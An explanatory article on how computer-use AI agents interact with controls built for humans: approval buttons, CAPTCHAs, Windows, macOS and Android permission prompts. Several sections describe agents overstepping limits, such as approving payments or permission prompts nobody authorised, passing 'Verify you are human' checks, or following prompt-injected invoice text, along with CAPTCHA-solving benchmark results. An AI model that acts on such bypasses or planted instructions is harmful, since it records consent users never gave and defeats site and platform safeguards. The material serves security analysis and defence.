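# Security controls that assume a human at the keyboard, and computer-use agents

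## What a click is taken to prove, and what a computer-use agent is

Many security controls require an action that their designers expected only a person to perform, such as clicking "Allow", solving a puzzle or copying a code from a text message. A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its ordinary interface, by reading the screen or page and issuing clicks and keystrokes. It can perform many of these actions itself, often in accounts its user has already logged into. The control may then record consent that no person gave, even though it is working as designed.

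### How an agent operates a computer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the basic loop in its developer documentation. The model connects to the computer only through an ordinary program, which sends the model the user's task and a screenshot. The model returns an abstract request, such as to move the mouse to a certain point, and the program carries it out, captures the result and sends it back. The model then picks its next action, and the loop runs until the task is complete. Some agents also read the list of buttons, fields and labels that a browser or operating system keeps for its own use. These agents can identify a button exactly, while an agent with only a screenshot has to work out from the pixels where the button is.

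In their survey *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) write the agent's loop as a policy π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c). At step t, the agent chooses an action aₜ based on its internal state hₜ, its current observation oₜ, the user's goal g and a set of constraints c. The observation is always partial. Windows change while the model is working, and a permission prompt (a question the operating system or browser asks before it grants a program or website access to something) can appear after the agent has formed its plan. They also distinguish the action the model selects from the permission the system exercises as a result. The model may select "click at this point", but whether the click closes a cookie notice or empties an account depends on what is under the pointer and who is logged in.

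Where the agent runs matters a good deal. Anthropic's first public version, a 2024 beta, worked only inside a virtual computer with a few sealed-off programs and a limited browser (Furze, *Computer Using AI is Solved*, 2026). In March 2026, Anthropic announced a research preview in which Claude points and clicks on the subscriber's own screen (*Put Claude to work on your computer*, 2026). Anthropic warns in its help pages that this mode has no sandbox (a sealed-off environment) between Claude and the user's applications. Business customers got the feature in beta on 20 November, and it stays off until an organisation's owner turns it on (Faisal, *Anthropic Brings Claude Computer Use to Business Plans*, 2026).

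Google began offering computer use to developers in June, in its Gemini 3.5 Flash model, as Abdullahi reported in *Gemini 3.5 Flash Gains Native Computer Use for Real-World AI Automation* (2026). On 19 November it added computer use to the Gemini app for Mac, for paying subscribers in the United States, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google's Gemini Can Now Control Mac Devices on Users' Behalf* (2026). In July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent interface for desktop, mobile and web, and withdrew its Atlas browser after ten months, as Hale reported in *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* (2026). In September it released GPT-6 Astra with computer use as a headline feature. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model fills in forms and moves across webpages "often at superhuman speed", as quoted in Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra,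 its most powerful model yet* (2026). By November OpenAI was offering such agents to clinics for jobs like copying details from a patient's record into an insurer's portal, according to its *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026).

These systems improved quickly over the year. At the March launch, Anthropic said computer use was still early compared with Claude's ability to write code. In September, Furze tried the newest models on everyday tasks and judged the problem mostly solved. Forlini noted the same month, however, that most people do not yet work this way.

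An agent on someone's own desktop can reach whatever that person has open, which may include email, a bank account and an employer's systems. Some designs limit this access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser*, the browser added to the Cowork desktop app in August can't use the user's own tabs and logins unless the user shares them. For the riskier case, where the agent does have this access, Anthropic mostly advises users to take care. Its help pages tell them to be deliberate about sites where they are signed in, and add that computer use runs without the permission checks that apply to Cowork's other tools.

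### Three inferences from one click

Anyone who builds a control around a click infers that a person is present, has read what is on display, and wants this action. The click itself consists only of a position and a time. The inferences rested on the assumption that clicks come from a person who is using a mouse and looking at the screen.

A bank's web page has an "Approve payment" button beneath a recipient, an account number and an amount. The owner of a small firm has asked her agent to deal with this week's invoices. The agent opens the bank's site, where she is already logged in, fills in a payment and clicks the button. The bank now holds an approval, which is its system's record that a person agreed to a particular action.

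She may not have been at the computer. Anthropic's March release lets a user assign tasks from a phone, so she could have been on a train. She could also have been at the same computer and still known nothing about the payment. Claude can now work in the background while its user does something else, and it waits for a pause in the user's typing if it needs the keyboard, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously*. Gemini for Mac also works in a background window, as Levytam reports in *Gemini for Mac Can Now Use Desktop Apps and Websites for You* (2026). Her being at the computer is the more awkward case for the bank, because it could correctly establish that a person had recently moved the mouse on that machine without learning who approved the payment.

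She has not read the page either. The recipient and the account number went to the model as part of a screenshot. The model might compare the figures more carefully than a tired person would, in which case the payment was arguably better checked than usual. But she might have recognised that her supplier does not use that bank if she had read the page herself. The page can also change between the screenshot and the click, so the agent may approve something slightly different from what it examined. Chen and colleagues list this among the ordinary hazards of acting by mouse and keyboard.

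She also may not want the payment. "Deal with the invoices" could mean pay them, file them, or point out the odd ones, and the agent chose one meaning and acted on it. Even if it understood her correctly, a small error in coordinates could have made it click the neighbouring button.

A control that establishes one of the three facts, that she is present, that she has read the page or that she wants the payment, does not establish the other two. If she had dictated the supplier, the account number and the amount that morning, the payment would be exactly what she wants even though she is absent and has not seen the page. The agent can also click before she says no while she sits watching, when she may have read every line.

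The inferences were never very safe, because people often approve things they have not read. But the bank could respond to a careless person by making the warning larger or delaying the button for a few seconds. If an agent is clicking instead, the larger warning goes to the model, and the owner of the firm still does not see it.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Suppose a fraudster plants a line of text in one of the invoices to redirect the payment. If the agent follows it, this is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a page, email or file as instructions from its user. Chen and colleagues describe software environments as "mixed-trust by default", because the user's wishes, harmless interface text, retrieved documents and an attacker's words can all arrive in the same stream of observations. The model has to work out which of these words carry the user's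 authority, and it can get this wrong.

Developers try to catch such cases. Anthropic scans the model's internal activity for signs of injection during computer use, and says the aim is to minimise the risk. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming tool, says that Claude checks each action and flags suspicious on-screen content, but also warns that the trust boundary differs from that of its sandboxed tools.

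The underlying problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use, so the operators had given it permission to write in its home directory, which also contained the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost.

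A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone gets to use that authority on their behalf. At Tymshare, the compiler had the right to access the billing file and the user did not, but the compiler had no way to specify that a request should use the user's authority instead of its own. Hardy considers the obvious fixes, such as having the compiler check for forbidden file names, and finds that each one either misses other sensitive files or blocks legitimate requests. He prefers capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it, so that whoever names the file must also supply the permission.

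An agent in a logged-in browser is in the same position as the compiler, but has far more authority that someone else could use through it. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from a security company, makes this comparison and predicts that AI agents will make such deputies more common. In Hardy's account, the compiler's code for writing output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong later, when somebody gave the compiler an extra permission. Similarly, the bank did not have to introduce a mistake for "Approve payment" to stop meaning what it used to mean, because the change came when the firm's owner let an agent use her mouse.

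### The trusted path, and what agents change

In the 1980s, the US Defense Department was already concerned about software that gets between a person and a security decision. Its computer security criteria, which graded how far users could trust a system, included a requirement for a trusted path, meaning a channel between a person and trusted code that other software can neither imitate nor operate. The two highest grades required this channel whenever a user needed a reliable connection to the system's protected core, for instance to log in or change security level. Only the user or the protected core could open the channel, and the user had to be able to distinguish it unmistakably from every other channel. Windows uses a later form of this idea at login, when it reserves the key combination Ctrl+Alt+Delete for itself so that a fake login screen cannot intercept it.

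The definition guards against two tricks. In the first, software imitates a dialog, and the person types a password into the forgery. In the second, software operates a genuine dialog, and the system treats the program's input as the person's. Agents mostly raise the second problem, which is also an old one, and operating systems have gained defences against simulated input over the years.

Those defences were meant to stop programs that had no permission to click for the user, but people now install an agent and give it control of the mouse and keyboard because they want it to click. A rule that separates permitted programs from forbidden ones therefore permits the agent. Agents also handle unexpected situations better than traditional automation scripts, which follow steps that a programmer wrote for windows the programmer had seen. An unexpected dialog will usually stop a script or make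 it go wrong, but an agent can read the dialog, work out which button lets the task continue, and press it. Security designers can now rely less on unfamiliar wording or a rearranged window to slow automated software down a little. A trusted path still works against an agent, provided that the agent can't produce the input that opens or answers it.

### Three situations

The same click on "Approve payment" can come about in three ways, and the difference matters for judging any control.

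The user may want the agent to pass the control. For example, a firm's owner who has checked an invoice and told the agent to pay it would be annoyed if the agent called her back to press a button. Any objection would come from another party, such as a bank that requires the account holder to approve payments in person, or a website operator who wants only human visitors.

The agent may pass the control even though nobody told it to approve anything and nobody attacked it. It clicks because a dialog is blocking its task. In practice, this situation can be hard to distinguish from the previous one, because the difference depends on how much a person meant by a phrase like "deal with the invoices".

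An attacker may also steer the agent, typically by prompt injection, so that the click serves someone neither the owner nor the bank knows is involved.

A remedy for one of these can be useless for another. Better detection of planted text does nothing about an agent that approves payments on its own initiative. A confirmation prompt, in which the agent product asks its user a question before the agent acts, may well catch that agent, but it only slows down an owner who has already decided to go ahead. Evidence about one case does not always apply to another either. If an agent gets past a control when a researcher asks it to, this shows that the agent can do it. Measuring how often an agent would do it unasked, or under an attacker's influence, takes a different experiment.

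## CAPTCHAs and other tests that a visitor is human

A CAPTCHA is a test that a website uses to decide whether a visitor is a person or a program. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In a 2003 paper, Luis von Ahn and three colleagues proposed building security on problems that people find easy and artificial intelligence had not yet solved. For example, if people can read warped letters and programs can't, a website can keep programs out of a form by requiring visitors to read some. They argued that even a broken CAPTCHA would have a benefit, because whoever wrote a program that passed it would have solved a hard problem in AI.

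A CAPTCHA can be useful even if software can solve it. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the premise as economic: the task should take little effort for a person and a lot for a program, so that anyone who registers accounts or copies pages at machine speed must spend that effort every time. A CAPTCHA is therefore more effective against bulk activity, such as registering ten thousand accounts in an afternoon, than against any single visit. It also supports only one of the inferences that people draw from a click, which is that a person is present.

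### From warped letters to a checkbox

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* how websites changed their tests as machines learned to pass them. After neural networks learned to read distorted text better than people do, websites switched to grids of photographs, which image-recognition models also learned to solve. Websites then introduced small games, such as rotating an object or matching icons, but multimodal language models (models that take in pictures as well as text) now often solve these. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle of one common kind, picking out an animal, and 80–90% of a harder kind called Bingo, where the visitor swaps two cells of a grid to complete a line.

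Site operators had meanwhile begun to move away from puzzles. In 2014 Google introduced a checkbox labelled "I'm not a robot". The tick itself proves very little, so Google judges whether a visitor is human mostly from signals that the page collects in the background. Cloudflare, a company that screens traffic for many websites, has a similar box called Turnstile. It checks mouse movements, click timing and the browser's fingerprint, according to the website 3DTested. A browser fingerprint is the combination of details, such as screen size, fonts and time zone, that a browser reveals to any page it opens. Visitors whose signals look ordinary get through by ticking the box or without doing anything, and those whose signals look doubtful may get a puzzle.

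In April 2026, Google announced Fraud Defense as the successor to reCAPTCHA, its CAPTCHA service, in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026). InfoQ (2026) reported that it supplies risk scores with codes for the reasons, and that the site's owner can write rules that act on them. Zhen, who manages the product, gave a commercial reason for hiding the test: "friction kills conversion", meaning that visitors who meet an obstacle leave without buying.

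A puzzle requires the visitor to do something that is hard for programs, whereas a visitor can get a good score just by resembling the site's human visitors. An agent that works in an ordinary browser on its user's own computer already resembles them in several respects.

### The box that ChatGPT agent ticked

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks in a web browser, in mid-July 2025. Later that month, a Reddit user posted screenshots of it using a conversion site that displayed Cloudflare's "Verify you are human" box. The agent wrote that it would click the box to complete the verification, then clicked it, reported that "the Cloudflare challenge was successful", and went on to the Convert button.

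ChatGPT Agent passed the behavioural screening that determines whether to present an image puzzle, and no puzzle appeared, as Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent casually clicks through "I am not a robot" verification* (2025) points out. The Reddit screenshots are therefore evidence that the scoring let an AI system through, but they don't show whether the agent could have solved a puzzle or how often the checkbox would let it pass. The OECD's *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns* notes that the story rests on those screenshots, without independent verification, and that one commentator tried to reproduce the behaviour and failed.

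It is easy to read too much into the agent's narration. The box was labeled "Verify you are human", and the agent used the label's words to describe the next step of its task. No attacker was directing the agent, and its user wanted the file converted, so only the website had grounds to object.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, May 2026) provides firmer evidence. The researchers set up a website, switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, and sent seven browsing agents to it. Six completed their tasks, including ChatGPT agent, although Cloudflare blocked some of its requests. Manus, the one that failed, is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identifies itself. These controls are separate from the checkbox, and the result does not confirm the Reddit story, but it makes the story easier to believe.

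### How agents do on current puzzles

*HLL* (short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification"; Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight multimodal models on ten types of puzzle. Each model operated the puzzle page as an agent until it submitted an answer or ran out of time or steps. The table gives percentage success rates on clean pages at normal difficulty. The last column is for a stricter version of eight of the puzzle types, in which the agent's recorded actions also had to pass a check.

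| Puzzle type | Average of eight models | Best model | Best model, actions also checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy distorted text | 84.8 | 100.0 | not tested |
| Drag a jigsaw piece into place | 55.5 | 97.8 | 29.8 |
| Align a slider | 54.0 | 98.3 | 48.3 |
| Logic and arithmetic | 53.3 | 96.3 | not tested |
| Pick images of a category | 47.3 | 98.0 | 51.5 |
| Choose the missing patch | 44.5 | 98.3 | 50.3 |
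| Click objects in a photo, in order | 43.0 | 96.5 | 50.5 |
| Rearrange a board to make five in a row | 38.0 | 88.0 | 90.3 |
| Restore a scrambled image | 25.3 | 96.5 | 50.3 |
| Click icons in order | 21.0 | 55.5 | 20.3 |

The best model's scores matter more to a site's owner than averages across models, because anyone who wants to get past a CAPTCHA can choose that model. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90%, against 73.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 70% for GPT-5.4 and under 10% for Qwen-Max. It had serious trouble only with the ordered icons and the board puzzle, and scored 63% on the latter. Surrounding the CAPTCHAs with distracting web content lowered its average to 79.2%. On harder versions of five CAPTCHA types, it scored 62% and GPT-5.4 scored 37%.

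The check on the agent's actions made a much bigger difference. Song and colleagues score an attempt as S = 1[ŷ = y] · V(τ). The first factor is 1 if the submitted answer ŷ matches the correct answer y, and V(τ) is 1 if the record of actions τ satisfies the rules for that puzzle type. Otherwise, each factor is 0. For instance, a slider must have moved along a continuous path, and every move on a board must be legal. Across the eight puzzle types that have such rules, Opus 4.6's score fell from 88% to 23.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 45%.

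HLL has no human baseline, which matters most for this last result. A rule that rejects three-quarters of an agent's attempts would not be worth using if it also rejected one customer in five, and HLL does not show whether it would. Song and colleagues also wrote the rules for a simulator and do not claim to reproduce what commercial services check.

### Puzzles built around what agents miss

Liu and colleagues looked for tasks that people do without thinking and agents get wrong, rather than making old puzzles harder. Some tasks depend on the structure of a scene, such as identifying the correct reflection in a mirror. Others require the visitor to follow movement over time, count exactly or remember how a die has rolled. The last group requires a precise action, such as a drag. In one failed attempt at a jigsaw puzzle, the agent inspected the page and pressed Submit without dragging a piece.

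People solved 98.8% of these puzzles and took 31 seconds on average. The best of six models, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, solved 5.9%. Gemini 3 Flash solved 3.2%, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 3%, and the other three solved about 1% each. No model solved any puzzle in 11 of the 27 types. The best result on a single type was Opus 4.5's 60% on a static jigsaw, followed by GPT-5.2's 40% on counting colours. More reasoning helped only slightly, raising Gemini 3 Flash from 0.6% at its lowest setting to 3.2% at its highest.

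Some of this gap comes from how the puzzles were selected. The researchers kept a puzzle type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of a pilot set and people solved more than 90% of a sample. The other models' failures are better evidence because the researchers didn't use those models to select the puzzles. But the numbers are small. GPT-5.2's scores by type all come in steps of 20 points, which suggests there were five puzzles of each type. In that case, 5.9% would be eight puzzles out of 135.

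Liu and colleagues also argue that attacks would cost too much, citing the $3,122 spent on their GPT-5.2 run, but their Gemini 3 Flash run cost only $6.50. If that run covered all 519 puzzles, its 3.2% success rate works out to roughly 40 cents per puzzle solved. Limiting the number of attempts would protect a site more than the price of the model would.

*Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a test based on motion perception. Each puzzle is a three-second looping video of moving dots, with six possible answers. In a single frame the dots look like noise. When the video plays, some of the dots move differently from the background, and a person sees a word, a rotating object or a human figure performing an action. Thirty participants averaged 99.6% accuracy. Ten models, working as agents through a standard browser framework, averaged between 13.8% and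 16.8%, where guessing would give 16.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 20.8% with its native computer-use tools.

In a control version that removed only the moving background, GPT-5.4's score in the browser framework rose from 16.8% to 61.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 13.8% to 68%. So the agents could operate the page and often recognise the target, but they could not separate it from the dots around it. Giving the models frames from the video directly, without a browser, raised the best score only to 20.9%. The study covers general-purpose models, not software written for this puzzle, and Zhang and colleagues say they do not claim that machines will never solve it.

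The weak point of the whole approach is that such gaps may not last. Every earlier type of CAPTCHA also began with a wide gap. Liu and colleagues generate endless new puzzles, which stops a model from memorising answers but not from learning the skill. Two models of the same generation can already differ by as much as the gap these designs depend on. Claude Opus 4.6 restored 96.5% of HLL's scrambled images, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 restored none. None of the three benchmarks includes GPT-6 Astra or any other model of its generation, so their scores are probably lower limits on what an agent can do today.

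Reports from September 2026 describe both a failure and a success by AI systems. Anthropic published a transcript in which a Claude model, so powerful that the company restricts access to it, had to find the shape that didn't match the others. It checked the images repeatedly until the challenge expired (Schneier (2026), *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*; Capelouto (2026), *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*). The same week, the Korean news agency Yonhap reported that an AI system had completed a 48-stage CAPTCHA-themed puzzle (심 (2026), *AI도 '인간 인증' 통과…이제 사람은 어떻게 증명할까*). These are single episodes, but together they suggest that ability still varies greatly from one puzzle to the next. Defenders can use that variation, but they can't count on any particular puzzle to stop an AI system.

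Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs can be especially hard for users with disabilities. A blind visitor can't solve a puzzle made of moving dots, so the site needs an alternative, which an agent can also choose.

### Recognising agents by how they move

The steep drop under HLL's action check suggests that a site could judge visitors by how they work and ignore their answers. Wang and colleagues tested this on their website, where seven agents and 56 undergraduates booked a flight, shopped and wrote in a forum. A script recorded their browser fingerprints and their typing, scrolling and mouse movements. The researchers then trained a classifier to identify whether each session came from a person or an agent, and which agent.

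They report an F1 score, which combines the share of the classifier's identifications that were right with the share of each kind of session it found. A perfect score is 1. The classifier scored 0.999 using behaviour alone but 0.82 using browser fingerprints alone, partly because three of the agents could present the same fingerprint. The agents' pointers jumped straight to the point they clicked, whereas a person's pointer moves across the screen to get there. Several agents pasted text or filled in fields without typing, and those that did type left only milliseconds between keys.

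The classifier performed worse on a task it had not been trained on, scoring between 0.63 and 0.80 with behaviour alone and above 0.93 with behaviour and fingerprint together. The combined method needed about a minute of activity to reach its best accuracy, which is longer than many visitors spend on a login page. It also can't identify an agent missing from its training data.

None of the seven agents was trying to avoid detection, and the habits that distinguish them from people are by-products of how developers built them. Wang and colleagues expect an arms race here too, in which more human-like agents weaken these signals. People who navigate by keyboard because of a disability produce no mouse movement, and a study of 56 students can't show how often the classifier would mistake them for agents. Every recorded session also belonged entirely to a person or entirely to an agent, so the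 study does not cover computers on which the two take turns.

### Tokens that vouch for a visitor

Another approach replaces the test with an assurance from a third party the site trusts. Apple has built a version called Private Access Tokens into iPhones and Macs since 2022. Apple confirms that a device is genuine and its account is in good standing, a separate company issues a token, and the browser passes the token to the site, all without any action by the visitor.

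A blind signature keeps the issuer from learning which site the token is for. In the RSA version, the issuer publishes a key (N, e) and keeps a matching secret d. The browser takes the token's content m, picks a random number r, and sends m·rᵉ mod N. The issuer raises this to the power d, which undoes e, and returns mᵈ·r mod N. The browser divides by r to get mᵈ, a valid signature on content that the issuer never saw. The site can check the signature but can't learn from it who the visitor is.

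Such a token proves that a genuine device is involved, but not who is operating it. The browser fetches the token without any action by the user, so an agent working in the browser on its user's Mac would presumably present one too. Heise's *Instead of picture puzzles* reports that Google's new challenge does require the visitor to act, by scanning a QR code instead of solving a picture puzzle. Scanning the code involves a second device, which helps only as long as the agent can't operate that device too.

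Personhood credentials, which Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed in a 2024 paper, are meant to certify a human being instead of a machine. An issuer would give each person at most one credential, and the holder could use it on many sites without the sites or the issuer being able to link the visits. The limit would make it hard to open ten thousand accounts, which is what CAPTCHAs were originally meant to prevent. A holder could still pass the credential to an agent, so the site would know that a real person was behind the visit, but not whether that person was at the keyboard.

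The cryptography hides where people use their tokens, but an issuer still has to check who qualifies. For a personhood credential, this means using official documents, biometrics or something equally intrusive. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered Worldcoin, which issues such credentials after scanning people's irises, to stop collecting data in Spain. Device tokens shut out different people, such as those with old phones, shared computers or operating systems that no large company vouches for. In 2023, Google dropped a proposal to let websites check the integrity of a visitor's browser and device, after critics objected that sites would use it to block software they did not like.

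### Whether to stop a customer's agent

Suppose the owner of the small firm sends her agent to order printer paper, and the shop's checkout presents a CAPTCHA. She could have placed the order herself, so the test hinders a sale that both sides want. CAPTCHAs are hardest on people who have difficulty seeing a screen or controlling a mouse, and these people may also gain the most from an agent. Google sells Fraud Defense partly on this reasoning. On the product page, *The trust platform for the agentic web*, Google Cloud promises to stop malicious scrapers while "welcoming legitimate AI agents".

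But the shop has reasons for caution. Wang and colleagues note that the abilities that let an agent buy paper also let it try stolen passwords, copy a whole catalogue or buy up tickets for resale. Agents also take up server capacity and distort visitor statistics. An honest customer's agent may follow instructions planted by an attacker, leaving the shop with a disputed order. And if a site releases a limited supply first come, first served, a few hundred honest customers with fast agents can crowd out everyone who orders by hand.

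In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over purchases that Perplexity's Comet browser made for its users. Amazon objected that Comet concealed that it was an agent, and argued that a site may decide whether to admit agents. Perplexity answered that an agent working for a user has the same rights on the site as that user.

Whether a site should block agents depends on what it is protecting. A shop worried about bulk orders can limit orders per account or payment card, and turning away a customer's agent would lose a sale for little extra safety. An online exam or a poll of residents needs the person's own answers, which an agent cannot supply even with that person's permission. Yonhap reports a general shift from blocking robots to checking what authority an agent has. Some agents already sign their requests so that sites can recognise them, but signing is voluntary. For agents that do not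 sign, behavioural detection is not enough for the shop, because a classifier like that of Wang and colleagues can identify which product is visiting but not who sent it.

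## Permission prompts in the operating system

A website gets information about a visitor only through the browser. Every click passes through the operating system, which can often tell whether it came from a mouse or from another program. Windows, macOS and Android all use this information to stop programs from answering certain permission prompts. But they protect many other prompts less, and a user who installs an agent may grant it the permission it needs to answer them.

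### The secure desktop in Windows

The main permission prompt in Windows is User Account Control (UAC), which Microsoft introduced with Windows Vista. Even an administrator's programs normally run with the rights of a standard user. Windows shows the prompt before it lets a program install software for everyone or change a protected setting. An administrator can click Yes, while a standard user must enter an administrator's password or an equivalent credential.

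By default, Windows dims the screen and shows the prompt on the secure desktop, a separate desktop that, according to Microsoft's documentation, only Windows processes can access. An agent on the ordinary desktop can't click the prompt's buttons or capture them in a screenshot. Microsoft acknowledges that malware can draw a fake version of the dimmed screen. Clicking Yes on the fake prompt gives the malware no extra rights, because the answer never reaches Windows, but the malware may collect any password typed there.

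On the ordinary desktop, a program can send simulated input only to programs at its own integrity level or below. Windows assigns every running program a level, such as low, medium or high. In 2002 the security researcher Kristin Paget showed that a program with few rights could take over a more powerful one by sending messages to its window, because Windows assumed that programs sharing a desktop could trust each other. Microsoft added the rule, called User Interface Privilege Isolation, in Vista to block such attacks. If a medium-level agent clicks on an administrator's tool running at the high level, the click has no effect, and Windows does not report the reason.

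A program can also get rid of a prompt without clicking it. In the test version of Windows 7, Microsoft had stopped asking for approval when users changed Windows' own settings, including the strictness of UAC. In early 2009 the bloggers Long Zheng and Rafael Rivera showed that a program could turn UAC off with simulated keystrokes. Microsoft at first said the behaviour was intended. After several days of criticism, it moved the settings page to the high integrity level and made any change to UAC trigger a prompt.

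Microsoft does not class UAC as a security boundary, so it does not promise to fix every way around it. Users can also choose a setting that leaves the prompt on the ordinary desktop. More importantly for agents, these defences only cover administrator rights. A dialog for confirming a file overwrite or an invoice payment usually belongs to an ordinary program at the medium integrity level, and an agent at the same level can click it without any special permission.

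### Simulated clicks on the Mac

macOS asks about more things than Windows does. Mojave, released in 2018, extended its consent prompts to the camera, the microphone and one app's control of another. A year later, Catalina added screen recording and the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders.

In 2015 the security company Malwarebytes described an adware installer that clicked Allow for itself when macOS asked about access to the keychain, where the system stores passwords. Apple made its security prompts ignore simulated clicks. But in August 2018 Patrick Wardle, who researches Mac security, told the DEF CON hacker conference that he had found a way past this filter through a mistake in his own test code. The filter blocked simulated clicks only in their usual form, but macOS also accepted an unusual one. Malware already on the Mac could therefore approve a kernel extension, which is code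 that runs in the core of the operating system.

Mojave came out the following month and blocked simulated input from apps unless the user had granted them accessibility access. In 2019 Wardle reported a weakness in the exceptions Apple had made for some older apps.

Apple later made kernel extensions much harder to install. On Macs with Apple's own processors, a user who wants one from another company must first lower a security setting in recovery mode. According to Apple's platform security guide, the user can reach that setting only by holding down the power button as the Mac starts, which no program can do. Apple also describes a feature called secure intent, which links a physical button directly to the security chip and is designed so that even software controlling the kernel can't fake a press. An agent can't pass a fingerprint check either, at least where the system doesn't accept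 a typed password instead.

The ordinary consent prompts have no such link to hardware. Their protection depends largely on which apps have accessibility access.

### What the accessibility permission allows

Operating systems offer an interface that lets assistive software read and operate other programs. A screen reader, which speaks the contents of the screen to a blind user, uses it to identify a rectangle as a button labeled "Allow". Voice-control software uses it to press the button. An agent needs the same abilities. On a Mac, Claude's computer use requires accessibility access to click and type, and screen recording access to see the screen.

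Apple's user guide warns that an app with accessibility access also gets access to the user's contacts, calendar and other information. Contacts and calendars have their own consent prompts, but an app that can operate the Contacts app can read whatever Contacts displays.

Giving an agent accessibility access may also let it approve later prompts that the user did not foresee. Suppose the owner of the small firm grants this access on Monday, and on Thursday a video-calling app asks for the microphone in the middle of the agent's task. The agent can read the prompt and may be able to press Allow. Whether the click works depends on the prompt and the version of macOS, and Apple does not appear to publish a list of the cases where it does.

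Apple clearly wants a person to answer some of these prompts. An organisation that manages its employees' Macs can grant an app accessibility access centrally, but it can only refuse access to the camera and microphone, so the employee has to grant that herself. If she runs an agent with accessibility access, the agent may click to approve the prompt in her place, even though the rule was meant to guarantee her consent.

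Windows has no equivalent permission for ordinary programs, which can operate each other anyway. A special status called UIAccess lets assistive software operate programs that run at a higher privilege level. The software must be digitally signed and installed in a protected folder. UIAccess does not normally extend to the secure desktop, but it has been a weak point. Microsoft has been testing a successor to UAC, called Administrator Protection, which runs approved programs under a separate hidden account and is meant to be a true security boundary. James Forshaw of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, found nine ways around it and traced five of them to UIAccess. Microsoft has fixed all nine.

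### Android's limits on overlays and accessibility services

On an iPhone, an ordinary app has no general way to operate other apps. Android allows it through accessibility services, which can read other apps' screens and tap on them. Android also lets apps draw overlays, which are windows, such as chat bubbles, that float above other apps. A malicious overlay can cover a prompt with something that looks harmless, so that the user taps a button she can't see.

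In 2017 Yanick Fratantonio and three colleagues showed in *Cloak and Dagger* that an app with both permissions could take almost complete control of a phone. None of the 20 people who tried their demonstration noticed anything. Google has since restricted overlays. Android 8 stopped them from covering critical system windows, and Android 12 blocks most touches that pass through one app's overlay to another app. Android 12 also lets an app hide other apps' overlays while a sensitive screen is open.

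Limits on accessibility services came more slowly. Android 13 made it harder to grant accessibility access to apps from outside an app store. Since Android 14, an app can mark parts of its screen as sensitive, such as a bank's "Approve payment" button, so that only services declared as accessibility tools can read or operate them. Android 16 stops users from granting accessibility access during some phone calls, when a scammer may be dictating the steps. In early 2026, test versions of Android 17 changed Advanced Protection, an optional high-security mode, to deny accessibility access to every app that is not an accessibility tool, including automation apps and assistants.

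Google Play's rules now also bar apps other than accessibility tools from using the accessibility interface to plan and carry out actions autonomously, which is close to what a computer-use agent does. The rule applies only to apps in Google's store, not to software that a manufacturer builds into the phone.

A service with accessibility access can sometimes operate Android's ordinary permission dialogs, and banking malware has used such access to grant itself further permissions. A fingerprint check is safer because it requires a finger on the sensor. On phones that support it, Android Protected Confirmation is also safer because it shows an approval screen that Android itself can't alter.

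### The Doubao phone

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released a preview of its Doubao phone assistant on 1 December 2025. It ran on ZTE's Nubia M153 phone and could carry out tasks such as comparing prices across shopping apps. Because ZTE had built the assistant into the phone's system, the assistant could use a permission that lets software deliver taps to any window, and did not have to rely on an accessibility service. Android's documentation says this permission is not for third-party apps.

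Within days, users reported that WeChat had logged them out or refused to let them log in. Others reported trouble with Alipay, the shopping app Taobao and several banks' apps. Tencent, which owns WeChat, said it had taken no special action and its existing risk controls had probably reacted. ByteDance said the assistant acted only with the user's authorisation and handed control back for payments and identity checks, but on 3 December it stopped the assistant from operating WeChat. Two days later it announced restrictions on its use in banking and payment apps, some games, and apps that reward users for activity.

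The user and the phone's manufacturer had both agreed to the assistant, and nobody had attacked it. The companies behind the apps objected, as Amazon did to Perplexity's browser. Their controls could evidently detect that something unusual was operating the phone, although public reports don't show how. Security and business motives are also hard to separate here, since Tencent and Alibaba, which owns Taobao, compete with ByteDance and would lose attention and advertising if an assistant used their apps for people.

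Google has taken a more cooperative approach with its own assistant, Gemini. In February 2026 it announced that Gemini would operate a small selection of apps on some new phones, inside a virtual window separate from the rest of the device. This is probably safer than letting an assistant tap anywhere. It also means that Google, which writes Android's rules, has an agent that can do what those rules forbid many of its rivals to do.

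### Microsoft's agent workspace

In October 2025, Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* introduced Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks and types in Windows programs, and the agent workspace, where it works separately from the user. The agent has its own desktop and a standard account without administrator rights. Its programs run under that account, so Windows can distinguish its actions from the user's. The user can keep working on her own desktop, watch the agent's progress and take over. Microsoft also says that the workspace relies on security boundaries that the company will defend, a stronger promise than it makes for UAC.

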